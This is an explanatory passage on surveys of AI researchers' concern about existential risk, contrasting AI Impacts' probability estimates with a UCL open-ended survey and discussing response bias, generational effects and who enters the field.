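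People who fear AI often cite this last result because it suggests that sceptics have not heard the best arguments. An equally good explanation is that people who find the subject unconvincing after ten minutes are unlikely to learn its vocabulary. Field's result could help explain a difference between generations, since the terms spread through forums and courses that reached students first. But Gates found that senior researchers were more likely to have heard of alignment.

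### Five per cent or three per cent

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) reached a very different conclusion about what worries the field. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024, invited 99,516 of them at random, and analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. They asked people to answer "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, rather than to give probabilities.

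They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, using up to three per answer. The largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk. They presented this as a correction to the many newspaper warnings about extinction, and argued that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology.

The 3% and 5% figures are compatible. A researcher could think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction and a 90% chance that criminals will misuse it within a few years. She would put the probability of extinction at 5% but name misuse as her greatest worry. If 97 out of 100 researchers thought as she does, and the other three put extinction at 50% and worried about it most, the group's median estimate would be 5%, and 3% would name extinction as their greatest worry.

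| Measure | Result for the 100 researchers |
|---|---|
| Median chance of extinction | 5% |
| Average chance of extinction | 6.35% |
| Share who name extinction as their main worry | 3% |

Both surveys would have described this group correctly. A newspaper could report either that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction or that 97% of them worry more about something else.

It is less clear whether her answers make sense together. A 5% chance of extinction implies far more expected deaths than most people fear from misuse. She may care more about harms that are near and likely, or feel that she can do something about misuse and nothing about extinction. She may also mean only "unlikely" by "5%", and might give a much smaller number if she had to bet. People who think the extinction figures are inflated favour this last explanation, and neither survey can rule it out.

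Grace and colleagues also showed the AI Impacts respondents 11 possible problems and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and large-scale manipulation of public opinion came second with 79%. The two teams agree on the field's most common worries, though they chose different results for their headlines.

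The UCL figure for existential risk is also lower because related worries had their own categories. Alignment and control made up 4.0% of answers, advanced AI 2.0%, safety in general 1.6% and people losing their power over events 1.0%. The answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" was counted under safety and not under existential risk. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means human-level AI.) All five categories add up to at most 12%, and less if some answers fell into more than one. At 12%, they would be about as large as the largest single category in the list, though the categories for misuse and overuse together reach nearly 25%.

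Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledged in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the headline number "doesn't tell the full story". The share was about the same in universities and in industry, which she took as a sign that the language of existential risk had spread well beyond Silicon Valley.

O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries by gender, type of employer and three attitudes, but not by age or career stage. The attitude that mattered most was whether people thought AGI was inevitable, as 51% did. About 5% of these believers worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the people who rejected the idea. Hype was named by 10% of those who rejected it and 2% of believers. Two years earlier, Gates had found that hardly anybody who doubted that advanced AI would ever exist was worried about it. If younger researchers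 do worry more, one reason could be that they find human-level AI easier to believe in, but in the 2023 survey, time in the field had no significant effect on when people expected it to arrive.

### The dispute over methods

The two teams have criticised each other's work in print. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers who know how to build AI as if they could therefore predict its effects on the world. They also argue that asking for the probability of extinction directs people's attention to that danger and reduces deep uncertainty to a single number. They add that AI Impacts, which received funding from Open Philanthropy for its 2023 survey, has a particular interest in existential risk.

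Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that policies always depend on guesses about the future, and that rough guesses from thousands of well-informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. The answers also disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Much of the survey's money was paid to the people who took it, so that busy researchers with no special interest in the subject would reply.

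AI Impacts in turn thinks the UCL team had too few replies and did too little to find out whose opinions were missing. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% of the people invited finished it, and the team analysed the answers of the 4.3% who finished and clicked "yes" on a consent form. Nobody was paid to take part. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer them.

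A low response rate matters because people who don't answer may think differently from those who do. In the 2023 survey, about 1,560 people, or 58% of those who answered, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Invitations had reached 18,459 working addresses. If everyone who did not answer would have given a lower number, the true share would be 8%, and if they would all have given 5% or more, it would be 94%. For the UCL survey, the same calculation puts the share who worry most about extinction between 0.1% and 96%. The extremes are implausible, but where the true share falls between them depends on how closely the researchers who didn't answer resemble those who did.

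AI Impacts has better evidence on this point. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with 589 people who had not replied, and found differences too small to change the results much. According to AI Impacts, about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so the questions about extinction did not drive sceptics away. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the effects of superhuman machines. Among people who had hardly thought about the subject, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was still 5%, so committed worriers probably did not produce the result.

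None of this answers the UCL team's objection to the question itself. Someone who has hardly thought about extinction and says 5% may be reporting a belief or inventing a number on the spot, and a higher response rate does not make it possible to tell which. The AI Impacts survey is clearly the stronger source on how likely researchers say extinction is. UCL's open question better shows what comes to mind when nobody suggests an answer. The UCL survey also reached people who only use AI in other sciences, who might have less reason than conference authors to think about superintelligence.

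### Age, generation and calendar year

Even if a perfect survey found more worry among researchers aged 30 than among those aged 60, there would be several possible explanations. People may worry less as they get older, in which case today's 30-year-olds will calm down. This is an age effect. There could also be a generation effect, where people who trained after AlexNet see the subject differently and still will at 60. A third possibility is a period effect, which changes everybody's opinion at about the same time, as the release of ChatGPT might have done.

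More data alone cannot separate them. Suppose a statistician assumes that worry depends on all three in the simplest way:

worry = a × age + b × year of birth + c × calendar year

A person's age and birth year add up to the calendar year, give or take a few months. A statistician can therefore raise the estimated effects of age and birth year by the same amount per year, lower the effect of calendar year by that amount, and get the same predictions. This means that infinitely many combinations of the three effects fit any set of surveys equally well. The same problem arises with career length and the year someone entered the field. To choose between the combinations, people need some other reason to think that one of the effects is small.

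Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about AI risk within months, Hinton in his seventies and Bengio in his late fifties. Neither aging nor generation can explain such a quick change, so something about 2022 and 2023 must have caused it. But they are only two people, and the surveys found no rise in average worry over the same period.

Support for safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, a period in which many new people entered machine learning. If newcomers made up half of the 2022 respondents and the older half had not changed its mind since 2016, support among newcomers would have to be 89% to produce the overall figure, 40 points higher than among their seniors. None of the comparisons by career stage shows a gap close to that size, so some established researchers almost certainly changed their minds. Most of that change came before ChatGPT, since support rose by only one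 point in the following year.

Opinion may have moved again since then. In the 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress and 27% the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The increase is consistent with the alarm of 2026, but the two questions were different. A researcher can want a few leading companies to slow down and still hope for faster progress in medicine or robotics. AI Impacts also repeated its survey in 2024 with nearly the same questions as before, so its results are better for measuring change than a comparison of two different surveys.

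The best way to tell whether researchers are changing their minds or new generations hold different views is to survey the same people every few years. Researchers seem willing to take part, since 82 of the 86 people Gates contacted after the interviews replied. Even then, the follow-up would have to last a long time to distinguish the effects of getting older from those of living through rapid progress.

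### Who enters the field, and who leaves it

Worry can also become more common among younger researchers without anybody changing their mind. For example, a generation of 100 newcomers to machine learning might include ten who worry about extinction, the same share as in earlier generations. If student clubs and fellowships persuaded ten more people, all of them already worried, to enter the field instead of physics or law, 20 of the 110 newcomers would be worried, and the share would rise from 10% to 18%. Krueger entered the field in this way, as did many of those who came through donor-funded courses and fellowships. Few people could have done so in the 1980s, when nobody was recruiting students to prevent an AI catastrophe.

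Selection affects who answers a survey as well as who enters the field. The mostly junior forecasters whose predictions Epoch AI reviewed were about twice as likely as the conference authors surveyed in 2023 to see a substantial chance of an extremely bad outcome. But the forecasters already followed AI forecasts, so the difference should not be attributed to youth. In the 25 interviews on automated AI research, workplace predicted opinions better than seniority did, and surveys of published authors probably miss many people at frontier companies. In 2023, researchers in industry responded to Grace and colleagues' invitation at only 61% of the average rate.

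Surveys of authors also miss some of the most worried people. Some, like Kokotajlo, have left the companies for forecasting, government or campaigning. Others are safety researchers who post their work only on forums, so they do not appear on the lists survey teams use to find participants. Missing sceptics are harder to identify. A researcher who thinks the subject is silly may delete the invitation, and AI Impacts knows of a few people who refused to take part because of their opinions.
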